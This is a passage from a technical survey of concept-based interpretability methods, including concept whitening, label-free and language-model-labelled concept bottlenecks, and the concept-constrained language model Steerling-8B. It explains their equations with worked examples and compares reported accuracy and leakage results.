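$$\psi(Z) = W\,(Z - \mu \mathbf{1}^{\top}), \qquad W^{\top}W = \Sigma^{-1}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean activation and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how strongly each pair of units varies together. Afterwards, every axis has variance one and no two axes are correlated.

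Many matrices $W$ meet this condition. Chen and colleagues use ZCA whitening, $W = D\Lambda^{-1/2}D^{\top}$, where $D$ contains the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$ and $\Lambda$ its eigenvalues. *Keep Calm and Avoid Harmful Content* (2025), which uses the whitening step to make a model's answers safer, also describes PCA whitening, which differs from ZCA only by a rotation. For any orthogonal $Q$, $Q^{\top}W$ is also a valid whitening matrix, so the designer can rotate the whitened space without bringing the correlations back.

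Chen and colleagues choose the rotation with example pictures of each concept. If $X_j$ is the set of $n_j$ examples of concept $j$, and $z(x)$ stands for the activations for picture $x$, they look for

$$\max_{Q}\ \sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{1}{n_j} \sum_{x \in X_j} q_j^{\top}\,\psi\big(z(x)\big) \qquad \text{subject to } Q^{\top}Q = I$$

Column $q_j$ of $Q$ is the direction that becomes the axis for concept $j$. The condition $Q^{\top}Q = I$ makes the columns perpendicular and gives each length one. Without it, two concepts could get nearly the same direction, and training could raise the total by making the columns longer.

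### Stripes and bills on two axes

Suppose a layer has only two units, whose activations over all pictures have mean zero and the covariance matrix

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad W = \frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The correlation between the units is 4/5 = 0.8. The table shows the average activations for two invented sets of examples, birds with striped chests and birds with long bills. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.

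| Stage | Striped chest | Long bill | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before whitening | (1.9, 0.2) | (2.2, 2.9) | 0.68 |
| After whitening | (1.2, −0.5) | (0.5, 1.2) | 0 |
| After rotation | (1.3, 0) | (0, 1.3) | 0 |

For instance, the first whitened coordinate for striped chests is (2 × 1.9 − 0.2)/3 = 1.2. The best rotation has columns $q_1 = (12, -5)/13$ and $q_2 = (5, 12)/13$, which point exactly in the directions of the two whitened averages.

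Before whitening, a post-hoc method might use the direction of the average striped bird to measure stripes. Striped birds would score 1.9 in that direction, but long-billed birds would score 2.5, so a high score would not indicate stripes. After whitening and rotation, striped birds average 1.3 on the first axis and long-billed birds average zero. Real averages are seldom exactly perpendicular after whitening, as these invented ones are.

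Concept directions overlap in practice. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) gives the example of "beard" and "necktie", which often occur together in pictures of men in a collection of face photographs. Chen and colleagues measured the overlap for seven kinds of object in ResNet-18. In the ordinary network, pictures of different objects had an average cosine similarity of about 0.74, compared with 0.05 after concept whitening. They also trained an ordinary network with an extra loss for classifying the objects, but the similarity stayed at about 0.74, so concept labels alone did not separate the directions.

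### Training the task and the rotation in turns

The method can start from a finished network. Chen and colleagues swapped in the new layer and trained for one more pass through the data, alternating between two steps:

1. For 20 batches of ordinary training pictures, they trained the network on its main task and kept $Q$ fixed.
2. They then fed in a batch of examples of each concept and updated only $Q$.

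The second step uses the Cayley transform,

$$Q \leftarrow \Big(I + \frac{\eta}{2}A\Big)^{-1}\Big(I - \frac{\eta}{2}A\Big)\,Q, \qquad A = GQ^{\top} - QG^{\top}$$

where $G$ is the gradient of the concept loss and $\eta$ the step size. This update can only rotate $Q$, so the axes remain exactly perpendicular. Orthogonality is thus a hard constraint, while alignment with the concepts is only an objective. Decorrelation is approximate on new pictures, because the finished network uses averages of $\mu$ and $W$ from training.

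Only the rotation learns from the concept examples. The layers below it learn from the main task, and nothing trains them directly to detect an aeroplane. If they cannot detect one, the rotation can at best find whichever of their features is most typical of aeroplane pictures.

This arrangement also allows the concept examples to come from a separate dataset. In the main experiments, the network classified scenes in photos from Places365, and the concepts were objects cropped from MS COCO photos. No image needed both a scene label and an object label, whereas a bottleneck usually requires both kinds of label for the same images.

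### Aeroplanes at different depths

Replacing one normalisation layer hardly affected scene recognition. These accuracies, in percent, are averages over several choices of layer and of three concepts:

| Network | Ordinary | With concept whitening |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 53.6 | 53.3 |
| ResNet-18 | 54.5 | 53.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 54.7 | 54.9 |
| DenseNet-161 | 55.3 | 55.5 |

Increasing the number of concepts from three to nine lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by less than half a point.

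To measure purity, Chen and colleagues computed each axis's AUC for distinguishing pictures of its concept from pictures of other objects. The axes were much purer when the new layer was deep in ResNet-18:

| Concept | Layer 2 | Layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| aeroplane | 0.818 | 0.993 |
| bed | 0.692 | 0.906 |
| person | 0.757 | 0.966 |

They were also generally purer than directions that post-hoc methods found in ordinary networks, or than the best single filter.

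At layer 2, the pictures that most activated the "aeroplane" axis showed white or grey objects on a blue background. The "bed" axis responded to warm colours and the "person" axis to vertical streaks of light on a dark background. At layer 12, a "horse" axis responded to shapes like horses' legs, and at layer 16 to horses' bodies. A picture of a blue bed ranked higher on "aeroplane" than on "bed" in the early layers, but lower in deeper ones.

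The descriptions of the early axes depend partly on how Chen and colleagues scored a picture. In a convolutional layer, each axis is a whole feature map, which they had to reduce to one number. They took the maximum in each small region and averaged these maxima. When they averaged the whole map instead, the "person" axis at layer 2 seemed to respond to dense texture rather than streaks of light.

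Even an axis in a deep layer may not fully match the concept it is named after. An image of a sunset without the usual blue sky rose in the "aeroplane" ranking from layer to layer. Chen and colleagues suggest that the network may use skies to detect aeroplanes.

### The most important axis had no name

In a medical experiment, ResNet-18 predicted whether skin lesions were malignant, using a dataset of 9,058 pictures. The researchers chose two concepts, a patient under 20 and a lesion at least 10 mm across, because the dataset recorded age and size. Balanced accuracy, which gives both classes equal weight, was 72.26% with concept whitening and 71.65% without.

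To measure each axis's importance, Chen and colleagues shuffled its values between pictures and divided the new loss by the old. The ratio for the age axis was about 1, which means it made little or no difference. The size axis was more important than roughly three quarters of the layer's 512 axes, but the most important was axis 76, which had no assigned concept. The researchers covered patches of the pictures to see where axis 76's activation fell most, and found that it responded mainly to the borders of lesions. Doctors treat an irregular border as an important sign of melanoma, but the dataset had no labels for it. Rudin told Duke Today (2020), the university's news site, that the method had revealed a shortcoming in the dataset.

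A bottleneck with only the age and size concepts could have used the border only through leakage. The network with concept whitening could use it, but 510 of the layer's 512 axes were unnamed and also fed the output. These unnamed axes form a side channel, so the named axes may explain little of a prediction. Interpreting axis 76 also required a post-hoc method and a person to judge its results.

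Hou, Xu and Chen (2024), in *Concept-Attention Whitening for Interpretable Skin Lesion Diagnosis*, tested the original method on two other collections of skin pictures, with 12 and 22 concepts. The table gives the AUC for diagnosis, in percent:

| Model | Derm7pt | SkinCon |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet | 89.48 | 80.85 |
| Best bottleneck-based model | 85.59 | 75.92 |
| Concept whitening | 86.50 | 79.49 |
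| Concept whitening with masks | 88.60 | 80.47 |

On Derm7pt, concept whitening beat the bottlenecks but fell three points short of the ordinary network, so it does not always preserve performance. Hou and colleagues think medical images are harder because one image often shows several concepts, and nobody has marked where each one is. Their version first trains a separate network to estimate which region shows a concept, then uses only that region to choose the rotation. This raised the average AUC for detecting concepts on Derm7pt from 74.8% to 77.4%, still far below the figures for cropped objects.

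Results outside image recognition vary more. In *Deep Interpretable Models of Theory of Mind* (2021), concept whitening raised accuracy from 73% to 84% in a model that predicts people's intentions. But when the researchers left out some of the concepts, the whitened model did worse than the ordinary one.

Proietti, Ragno and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI in drug discovery*, adapted the method to graph neural networks, which represent molecules as atoms joined by bonds. They tried five ways of scoring a concept's activation. For predicting whether a compound can enter the brain, one type of network had an AUC of 0.89 without whitening and between 0.89 and 0.97 with it. For predicting activity against HIV, the same type had an AUC of 0.80 without whitening and between 0.74 and 0.80 with it. Picking the best of the five settings favours the method. One extra pass of training gave very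 poor results here, so they allowed up to 50. *Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Classifying Structure and Magnetism in Delafossite Compounds* (2025) applies the technique to materials.

### Uncorrelated axes can share information

Whitening makes the axes uncorrelated, but it does not guarantee independence, the stronger condition that knowing one value reveals nothing about the other. Correlation measures only how well a straight line describes the relation between two values. For example, if one axis takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often and another always equals its square, their correlation is zero even though the first value determines the second.

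Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a small network that classified handwritten digits from 1 to 6 by whether they were less than 4. They aligned one axis with "is a 1" and another with "is a 2", and left "is a 3" for the unnamed axes. In most runs, only one of the two named axes became a good detector of its digit. They examined a run in which both did, with AUCs above 0.9. That run also passed Chen and colleagues' other checks, for correlation between axes and similarity between concepts.

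Even so, a second network that received any single axis could detect 1s, 2s or 3s with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 83% for always answering "no". The second network received the axis's whole feature map, which can show a digit's shape even if the single number used for the AUC does not. The original network's final layer also received only an average of each map, so it could probably use much less of this information. If the whitened layer is earlier in a network, the layers after it can use the whole map.

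The final weights were misleading too. The "is a 1" axis had a weight of 0.874 and the "is a 2" axis had a weight of 0.056, although the two digits matter equally for the right answer. The unnamed axes may have supplied the missing evidence for 2s, in which case the weights of the named axes are little help in understanding how the network recognised them. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest that if the concepts should be independent, training should directly minimise the information that different axes share.

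### Concepts that belong together

Perpendicular axes are a poor fit for concepts that often appear together, such as aeroplanes and skies. Suppose the average examples of the two are still only 60 degrees apart after whitening. The axes must be 90 degrees apart, so if both averages have length 1, the best rotation leaves each 15 degrees from its own axis. Aeroplane examples then average 0.97 on the "aeroplane" axis and 0.26 on the "sky" axis. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that complete decorrelation may be too strict, and propose grouping the axes and allowing correlation within groups but not between them. Hou and colleagues also plan to relax the orthogonality condition.

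The problem is worse for concepts that look alike. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used pictures of fruit and weeds in *Hierarchical Semantic Tree Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Classification*, with separate concepts for varieties of apple. With ordinary concept whitening, nearly all pictures fell in the same corner of a plot whose axes were the Melrose and Fuji apple concepts. At an early layer, the five pictures that most activated the Melrose axis were all of weeds.

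Dai and colleagues therefore arranged the concepts in a tree. They trained the rotation to make pictures of a general concept, such as "apple", also activate the axes of its varieties. Another loss pushes varieties of the same fruit apart, but keeps them closer to each other than to concepts farther away in the tree. In their plots, this separated the two apples better and grouped the apple varieties together. Accuracy was 69.5%, compared with 69.3% for ordinary concept whitening, a difference much smaller than the variation between runs.

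## Concepts supplied by language models

A concept bottleneck needs concept labels, which are expensive. The CUB dataset contains about 3.7 million of them. Labelling 4,500 concepts in each of ImageNet's more than one million training images would require at least 4.5 billion labels. Researchers have therefore begun to use existing AI models to choose the concepts and label the images.

### From class names to concept units

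Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, turn a trained image network into a bottleneck model in four steps:

1. They ask the language model GPT-3 which features are most important for recognising each class, what is often seen around it, and which broader categories it belongs to. They delete answers that are too long, nearly repeat a class name or another concept, or seem to be absent from the training pictures.
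2. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match pictures with text, turns every picture and every concept into a vector. The product of the two vectors is the concept's score for that picture.
3. They add a layer with one unit per concept to the network and train each unit to follow CLIP's scores for its concept. They then remove units that match the scores poorly on held-out pictures.
4. They fit a sparse linear layer that predicts the class from the concept units, with 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class.

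For step 3, let $q$ be a unit's activations over all training pictures and $p$ the CLIP scores for its concept, both scaled to mean zero and variance one. Training maximises

$$\text{sim}(q, p) = \frac{q^3 \cdot p^3}{\|q^3\|\,\|p^3\|}$$

where the cubes apply to each entry separately. A score three standard deviations above the mean becomes 27 times as large as a score one standard deviation above it, so the match depends mainly on the pictures with the most extreme scores.

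The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of four versions of each network. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes.

| Task | Unconstrained | Sparse final layer, no concepts | Label-free bottleneck | Label-free, dense final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.8 | 83.0 | 86.4 | 87.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.1 | 58.3 | 65.1 | 67.9 |
| CUB birds | 76.7 | 76.0 | 74.3 | 74.3 |
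| Places365 | 48.6 | 38.5 | 43.7 | 48.3 |
| ImageNet | 76.1 | 74.4 | 72.0 | 74.1 |

The label-free bottleneck was 2.4 to 5 points less accurate than the unconstrained network. A dense final layer recovered much of the loss on most tasks but made the model much harder to interpret. In one example, the ten largest contributions accounted for almost none of the decision.

People can also repair the sparse layer by hand. When the ImageNet model misclassified a hamper as a shopping basket, Oikarinen and colleagues raised the weight of "made of rope or string" for hampers and lowered it for shopping baskets. Five such edits, which changed ten weights in total, corrected 38 predictions on held-out pictures and made 17 correct ones wrong.

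Yue Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022) had built a similar model, LaBo, in *Language in a Bottle*. (Another Yang designed the sparse subnetworks.) LaBo uses CLIP's scores directly as concept values. For each class, an algorithm selects 50 phrases from GPT-3's descriptions, favouring phrases that distinguish the class from others and together cover the different ways it can look. Over 11 tasks, LaBo's average accuracy was 85.7%, compared with 87.4% for a linear classifier that used CLIP's image vectors without concepts. With only one training picture per class, LaBo's accuracy was 63.4%, compared with 51.7% for the linear classifier, because GPT-3's descriptions made up for some of the missing data.

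The concept names fitted the pictures less well. In a study by Yang and colleagues, people judged that on average only 14.1% of the ten pictures CLIP ranked highest for a concept matched it. Blurry pictures in some of the tasks explain part of this. When the researchers instead picked phrases at random from GPT-3's descriptions, the share rose to 22.5%, while accuracy fell by less than a point.

### Why meaningless concepts can work

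A model can reach high accuracy with meaningless concepts, so high accuracy is not good evidence that the concepts are meaningful. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024) prove this in *VLG-CBM* for the usual design, in which the concept layer and the final layer are both linear.

Suppose the underlying network describes each picture with $d$ numbers, $z$. An unconstrained final layer computes one weighted sum of them, $w^{\top}z + b$, for each of $C$ classes. A concept layer instead computes $k$ weighted sums, $W_c z$, and the final layer computes the class scores from these. If the entries of $W_c$ are random and $k$ is at least $d$, the concept values almost certainly determine $z$ completely. The final layer can then reproduce every class score exactly. With fewer concepts, the expected squared error for one class score is at most

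$$E(k) \le \lambda_{\max}\Big(1 - \frac{k}{d}\Big)\|w\|^2$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest variance of $z$ in any direction. The bound falls steadily with each additional random concept. For all $C$ classes together, the errors add up.

An invented example with $d = 2$ shows how this works. Suppose the unconstrained network identifies a song sparrow by the score $z_1 - z_2$. Somebody picks two arbitrary weighted sums and calls them "striped chest" and "long bill":

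$$A = 2z_1 + z_2, \qquad B = z_1 + 3z_2$$

The final layer can still compute the original score, because $0.8A - 0.6B = z_1 - z_2$, and swapping the two names would not change that score.

The label-free ImageNet model has 4,505 concept units, more than the 2,048 numbers its underlying network uses to describe a picture, so with a dense final layer, random concepts could match the unconstrained network. For the CUB birds, 211 concepts and 512 numbers already reduce the bound by 41%. LaBo uses 50 phrases per class, or 10,000 concepts for the 200 species. Trained concepts can match the unconstrained network with fewer units than random ones, since $C$ units are enough to store the $C$ class scores.

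### Five concepts per class

In the song sparrow example, the final layer needs both $A$ and $B$ to reproduce $z_1 - z_2$, so it cannot do so if it is limited to one concept. Sparsity therefore not only shortens the explanation but also limits how many arbitrary values the model can combine. This makes concepts that carry little information about the class by themselves less useful.

Srivastava and colleagues measure this with the number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of nonzero weights per class in the final layer $W_F$:

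$$\text{NEC} = \frac{\|W_F\|_0}{C}$$

where $\|W_F\|_0$ counts the nonzero weights for all $C$ classes together. The researchers recommend comparing models at the same NEC, such as five, which is few enough for a person to check.

Their own model, VLG-CBM, also changes where the concept labels come from. A language model proposes concepts for each class. Grounding DINO, an object detector that accepts text descriptions, then searches the training images for these concepts and draws a box around each one it finds. Srivastava and colleagues discard low-confidence boxes and concepts that never get a box, which removes ideas such as "loud music" that an image cannot show. They train the concept layer on the resulting yes-or-no labels, sometimes using images cropped to a single box so that the layer depends less on the background.

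The table gives accuracy in percent at an NEC of five. The random model has an untrained concept layer.

| Task and underlying network | Random | LaBo | Label-free | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CLIP | 67.6 | 78.7 | 84.1 | 88.6 |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.0 | 24.3 | 52.9 | 59.7 |
| CUB birds, CLIP | 25.4 | 42.0 | 31.4 | 60.4 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 41.5 | n/a | 60.3 | 73.2 |
| CUB birds, ResNet-18 | 68.9 | n/a | 53.5 | 75.8 |

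VLG-CBM was the most accurate in every row, and on most tasks random concepts did far worse than the best ones. In the last row, however, random concepts reached 68.9% and beat the label-free model by 15 points. The ResNet-18 in that row had already trained on the CUB birds, so its features probably separated the species well enough for a few arbitrary combinations to work. A low NEC therefore does not prove that the concept names are meaningful either.

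Limiting the number of effective concepts (NEC) makes the explanation more complete. When Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five largest weights per class in the bird models, 0.12% of VLG-CBM's predictions changed. The same step changed 49% of the label-free model's predictions and 81% of LaBo's in versions with no limit on NEC, so the top five concepts in those models would often not account for the answer.

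VLG-CBM's labels can also carry information about a picture's class that the concept names do not describe. Grounding DINO searches each training picture only for the concepts proposed for that picture's class. If the language model lists "black wings" for crows but not for blackbirds, every blackbird gets the label "no black wings". Limiting the number of effective concepts (NEC) cannot remove this extra information. In the extreme case, a unit would fire for only one species, and the classifier would need just one weight to identify that species.

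*AnyBottle* (October 2026) instead reduces the number of concepts used for each prediction. It adds concepts one at a time, each time choosing the one that best explains the remaining differences between the bottleneck and an unconstrained model. The finished model can stop after a few concepts for an easy picture and use more for a hard one.

### Machine labels compared with human labels

A more direct test compares the machine-made labels with labels from people. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) did this for three datasets in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*. They gave each AI model the same list of concepts that people had used. The table shows precision and recall in percent. Precision is the share of the labels a model assigns that are right, and recall is the share of the right labels that it assigns. LLaVA is a model that answers questions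 about pictures.

| Labelling model | Computer-drawn shapes | Faces | CUB birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 32 / 30 | 58 / 65 | 53 / 58 |
| Grounding DINO | 18 / 64 | 56 / 54 | 97 / 90 |
| LLaVA | 13 / 13 | 69 / 67 | 92 / 66 |

The labels were worst for the simplest pictures, in which the concepts are properties such as colour and shape. Debole and colleagues suggest that the models' training data included few such pictures. Newer models may label better, but a designer cannot check this on a new dataset without human labels.

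They also measured leakage. They ranked the concepts from least to most related to the task and trained two linear classifiers on the first $\ell$ of them, one with the true concept values and the other with the model's predicted values. If the predicted values give a better F1 score (a measure of accuracy that combines precision and recall), they must contain something that the concept names do not describe. The leakage score averages these gaps over all $\ell$:

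$$\text{LEAK} = \frac{1}{kZ}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\max\big(0,\; F_1^{\text{predicted}}(\ell) - F_1^{\text{true}}(\ell)\big)$$

The constant $Z$ makes the highest possible score 1. In the face task, predicting a person's gender from 39 other attributes, the score was 0.41 for a bottleneck with human labels, 0.42 for LaBo, 0.53 for the label-free model and 0.92 for VLG-CBM. On the birds it was 0.10 with human labels and at most 0.02 for the others, so machine labels do not always increase leakage. VLG-CBM's high score on faces is consistent with its results at a low NEC, because LEAK measures the concept values themselves, which a sparse final layer does not change.

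*Measuring What Matters* (2026) provides further evidence by correcting concepts in two bottleneck models trained on 25 CUB bird species. Correcting every concept raised accuracy from 39.6% to 70.6% in the model trained on human labels, but lowered it from 84.8% to 44.5% in the label-free model. These figures come from a single training run. The label-free model was much more accurate before correction, but its final layer evidently relied on something other than the true concepts. On images of skin lesions, averaged over several runs, corrections raised accuracy by 14.8 points with human labels and lowered it by 0.9 points without them.

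### Spreading a few human labels

In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) combine machine and human labels in a model called VH-CBM. They argue that CLIP usually places similar pictures close together, even though its individual labels are unreliable. People therefore label a few pictures, and the model spreads these labels to nearby pictures.

It does so with a Gaussian process for each concept, a statistical method that predicts a value from labelled examples and also estimates how uncertain the prediction is. The influence of one picture on another depends on the distance between their vectors:

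$$K(z_a, z_b) = \alpha^2 \exp\Big(-\frac{\|z_a - z_b\|^2}{2\rho^2}\Big)$$

At a distance of $\rho$, this is 61% of its maximum, and at $3\rho$ it is about 1%. Debole and colleagues started with 40 fully labelled pictures and added 60 in each of five rounds, asking for labels only on the concepts the model was least certain about. The 340 pictures were 0.7% of the training data for the shapes, 1.4% for the faces and 7% for the birds.

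In the next table, the first number is the F1 score on the task, and the second is the average AUC for the concepts. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. One version of VH-CBM uses vectors from CLIP, and the other uses vectors from DINO, an image model trained without labels.

| Model | Shapes | Faces | CUB birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck with all human labels | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.96 / 0.93 | 0.69 / 0.97 |
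| LaBo | 0.76 / 0.72 | 0.98 / 0.66 | 0.27 / 0.66 |
| Label-free | 0.96 / 0.72 | 0.99 / 0.68 | 0.67 / 0.45 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.49 / 0.68 | 0.98 / 0.62 | 0.60 / 0.91 |
| VH-CBM, CLIP | 0.99 / 0.95 | 0.98 / 0.82 | 0.80 / 0.92 |
| VH-CBM, DINO | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.97 / 0.83 | 0.88 / 0.94 |

The label-free model classified the birds about as well as the bottleneck with human labels, although its concept values were worse than guesses. LaBo reached 71.8% accuracy on the birds with its own much longer list of concepts, but did badly with the 112 human concepts. The underlying networks differ, but this is what one would expect if a long list helps partly by carrying more information, whatever the concept names mean.

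VH-CBM predicted concepts better than all three models that used no human labels. It also named birds more accurately than the fully labelled bottleneck, but its concept AUC was lower, so this advantage probably comes from better image features rather than better concepts. The Gaussian process is not always necessary. In two of eight comparisons, a linear classifier trained on the same vectors with equally few labelled pictures predicted the concepts about as well.

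### Captions in place of a list

The caption bottlenecks of Cagliyan and colleagues (July 2026) classify each image from AI-written captions, so they need no list of concepts. On CUB they reached 76.9% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for VLG-CBM and 86.7% for the most accurate of the other bottlenecks in the comparison. The captioning model is much newer than many of the image networks behind the other methods, so these figures are weak evidence about which design is better.

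Cagliyan and colleagues use a post-hoc method to find which words in a readable caption affect the classification. The method deletes a phrase and records how far the score for the class falls. They then group similar phrases into concepts for each class. Replacing VLG-CBM's own concepts with these raised its accuracy on CUB slightly, from 75.8% to 76.3% at an NEC of five.

They also tested whether people could change the prediction by editing captions. For the 20 species with the most errors, they added the most important phrase for the correct species to every caption, and accuracy rose from 41.7% to 55.5%. This confirms that the phrases affect the prediction, but it is not a realistic correction, because choosing the phrase required knowing the species, and they added it whether or not it fitted the bird in the picture.

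### Named concepts in a text classifier

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) applied the label-free method to language models in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*. In their classifier, ChatGPT proposes concepts for each class, and a model that turns sentences into vectors scores how similar each text is to each concept. They train a concept layer on these scores and add a sparse linear layer. Computing the similarity scores took about 1.6 hours, whereas asking a language model about every concept in every text would have taken about 267 million requests for the DBpedia dataset alone.

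Because these scores are often wrong, Sun and colleagues correct them automatically. If $S_j$ is a text's score for concept $j$, the corrected score is

$$S_j^{\text{corrected}} = \begin{cases} S_j & \text{if } S_j > 0 \text{ and concept } j \text{ belongs to the text's true class} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Task | Without correction | With correction | Unconstrained |
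|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 90.1 | 94.1 | 94.6 |
| Yelp reviews | 93.1 | 98.1 | 97.8 |
| News topics | 90.1 | 94.5 | 95.1 |
| DBpedia categories | 98.3 | 99.3 | 99.2 |

With the correction, the classifier was about as accurate as an unconstrained model. But the correction uses each review's class to set its concept labels. If a negative review calls the acting superb and the plot dull, the corrected score for "superb acting" is zero, because that concept is assigned to positive reviews. Training then teaches the unit to ignore praise in negative reviews, so the unit labeled "superb acting" partly represents whether the review is positive. At least some of the gain in accuracy may therefore come from leakage, as with VLG-CBM's labels.

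### Keeping concepts out of the unnamed path

Generating text is harder because a short list of concepts cannot supply all the grammar and facts needed to choose the next word. Sun and colleagues' generator, CB-LLM, therefore uses both named and unnamed units to choose each word. The unnamed units are a side channel, which can make the named units ineffective.

Suppose a model's next word is "wonderful" when its units' contributions add up to a positive total, and "dreadful" when the total is negative. The named unit for positive sentiment contributes 1, and the unnamed units, which also encode sentiment, contribute 3. If a user reverses the named unit to −1, the total falls from 4 to 2, so the model still writes "wonderful". If the unnamed units encoded nothing about sentiment, the same reversal would change the word to "dreadful".

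CB-LLM uses adversarial training to remove concept information from the unnamed units. A detector network learns to predict the concepts from these units while the language model is trained to remove the information the detector currently uses. This is a soft constraint because even if the detector does no better than chance, a stronger detector or the layer that chooses the next word might still recover the concept.

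Sun and colleagues report that the generator performed as well as ordinary language models and that people could steer its text by changing named units. They also built a chatbot in which such units detect toxic requests and let users control how it responds.

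## Steerling-8B: concept constraints in language model pretraining

Each concept list in Sun and colleagues' text models covers a single task, such as sorting news by topic. Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, learned more than 33,000 named concepts during pretraining. The San Francisco startup Guide Labs released it in February 2026, and Madsen and colleagues published the technical report in June. Classmethod's *Can You See What's Inside?*, an outside developer's account of running the model, traces the idea to the company's chief executive, Julius Adebayo, who co-wrote a 2018 paper on the failures of post-hoc explanations.

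Steerling-8B is a diffusion model, unlike most language models, which write from left to right, one token at a time. During training, a random share of the tokens is replaced with blanks, and the model learns to predict the missing tokens. To generate text, it starts with a block of 64 blanks and repeatedly fills in the one it predicts with the highest confidence. The model trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, mostly web text, and then on 150 billion more with a larger share of mathematics and code, a stage called mid-training.

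### Labelling a trillion tokens

Madsen and colleagues found no concept library broad enough for such varied text, so they built one with a system called Atlas. It has three stages:

1. An existing language model, Mistral-Small, reads 44 million chunks of text and writes 10 to 15 short tags for each, such as "fishing techniques" or "lighthearted". A chunk is a run of sentences, typically around 150 tokens long.
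2. A clustering method sorts the 14 million different tags into 80,000 groups. Atlas discards groups whose tags do not belong together, and Mistral-Small names and describes the rest. Merging near-duplicates leaves more than 33,000 concepts.
3. A smaller network learns to assign the concepts to any chunk, and then labels the whole training corpus of about 11 billion chunks.

The final list has 33,732 labels. About 80 describe tone, 38 describe references to demographic groups and 8 concern alignment. Most of the rest are topics, and science is the largest group.

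Mistral-Small also rated how well the labels fitted their chunks on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 means "moderately present". Concepts derived from the original tags averaged 3.50. The third-stage network's predictions, which were used to train Steerling-8B, averaged 2.94. Because Mistral-Small also wrote the tags, its ratings may miss errors in them, although people who rated a small sample gave scores about 0.4 points higher.

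### Do the names make sense to people?

A language model can give a fluent name to a group of tags that has no real theme. To check for this, Madsen and colleagues listed the words that are unusually common in each concept's chunks, measured by their lift:

$$\text{lift}(w, c) = \frac{P(w \mid c)}{P(w)}$$

If "lease" makes up 1 in 500 words in a concept's chunks and 1 in 50,000 words overall, its lift is 100.

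Nine people saw only these word lists for 100 concepts and wrote a name for each concept. They judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of cases and were incoherent or noisy in 17%. Eight people then rated how well several possible names fitted the lists for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where the names came from.

| Source of the name | Average rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
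| Atlas | 3.98 |
| another person | 3.50 |
| a different concept with a similar description | 2.72 |
| a nearby concept in a library classification | 2.08 |

The raters clearly preferred the Atlas names to the wrong ones, and slightly preferred them to names written by people. The second comparison may favour Atlas a little, because Mistral-Small had seen 50 to 100 tags for each concept, while people had only the word list. The study also covered only 34 concepts, or 0.1% of the library. The results suggest that most of the names describe real themes in the text, but the study did not test whether the matching units inside Steerling-8B represent those themes.

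### The hidden state as a sum

At each position in the text, the model's 32 transformer layers produce a vector of 4,096 numbers, the hidden state $h$. An ordinary language model multiplies $h$ by a vector $W_y$ for each possible token $y$ to get that token's score. Steerling-8B first passes $h$ through a concept module, which splits it into three parts:

$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon, \qquad \hat{k} = \sum_i k_i K_i, \qquad \hat{u} = \sum_j u_j U_j$$

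The number $k_i$, between 0 and 1, is the model's estimate of how likely known concept $i$ is to be present, and $K_i$ is a vector that the model learns for that concept. The known concepts are the 33,732 from Atlas. Another 101,196 unknown concepts work in the same way but have no labels, so training determines what they represent. The remainder $\varepsilon$ is whatever the two sums leave out. Because the last step is a simple multiplication, the token's score splits in the same way:

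$$\ell_y = \sum_i k_i\,(K_i^{\top} W_y) + \hat{u}^{\top} W_y + \varepsilon^{\top} W_y$$

For an invented example with vectors of two numbers, let $h = (3, 2)$ and let the vector for the token "lease" be $(2, -1)$. The two known concepts are "tenancy law", with vector $(2, 0)$ and value 0.9, and "formal tone", with vector $(0, 1)$ and value 0.5.

| Part | Share of the hidden state | Contribution to "lease" |
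|---|---|---|
| tenancy law | (1.8, 0) | 3.6 |
| formal tone | (0, 0.5) | −0.5 |
| unknown concepts | (1.0, 1.2) | 0.8 |
| remainder | (0.2, 0.3) | 0.1 |
| Total | (3.0, 2.0) | 4.0 |

Setting "tenancy law" to zero while keeping the other parts fixed lowers the score by exactly 3.6. No post-hoc estimate is needed.

However, the sum would be exact for any concept vectors, including meaningless ones. If the vector for "tenancy law" were $(0, 2)$, its contribution would be −1.8, the remainder's contribution would grow to 5.5, and the total would still be 4.0. The three parts always add up to $h$, so in the finished model the module does not restrict the output. One could split an ordinary model's scores the same way with random vectors. The split is informative only if training has made the remainder small and the concepts meaningful.

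*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes an earlier version of the module without the remainder, in which all information had to pass through known or unknown concepts. Madsen and colleagues, who kept the remainder, compared the two designs in a smaller model. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation, was about 31% without the remainder and 36% with it.

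### Four losses and teacher forcing

Training minimises the sum of four losses, which pretraining weights equally:

$$L = L_{\text{LM}} + L_{\text{concept}} + L_{\text{rec}} + L_{\text{indep}}$$

The language modelling loss, $L_{\text{LM}}$, trains the model to fill in the blanks correctly. Training also randomly removes some of the remainder so that the model learns not to depend on it.

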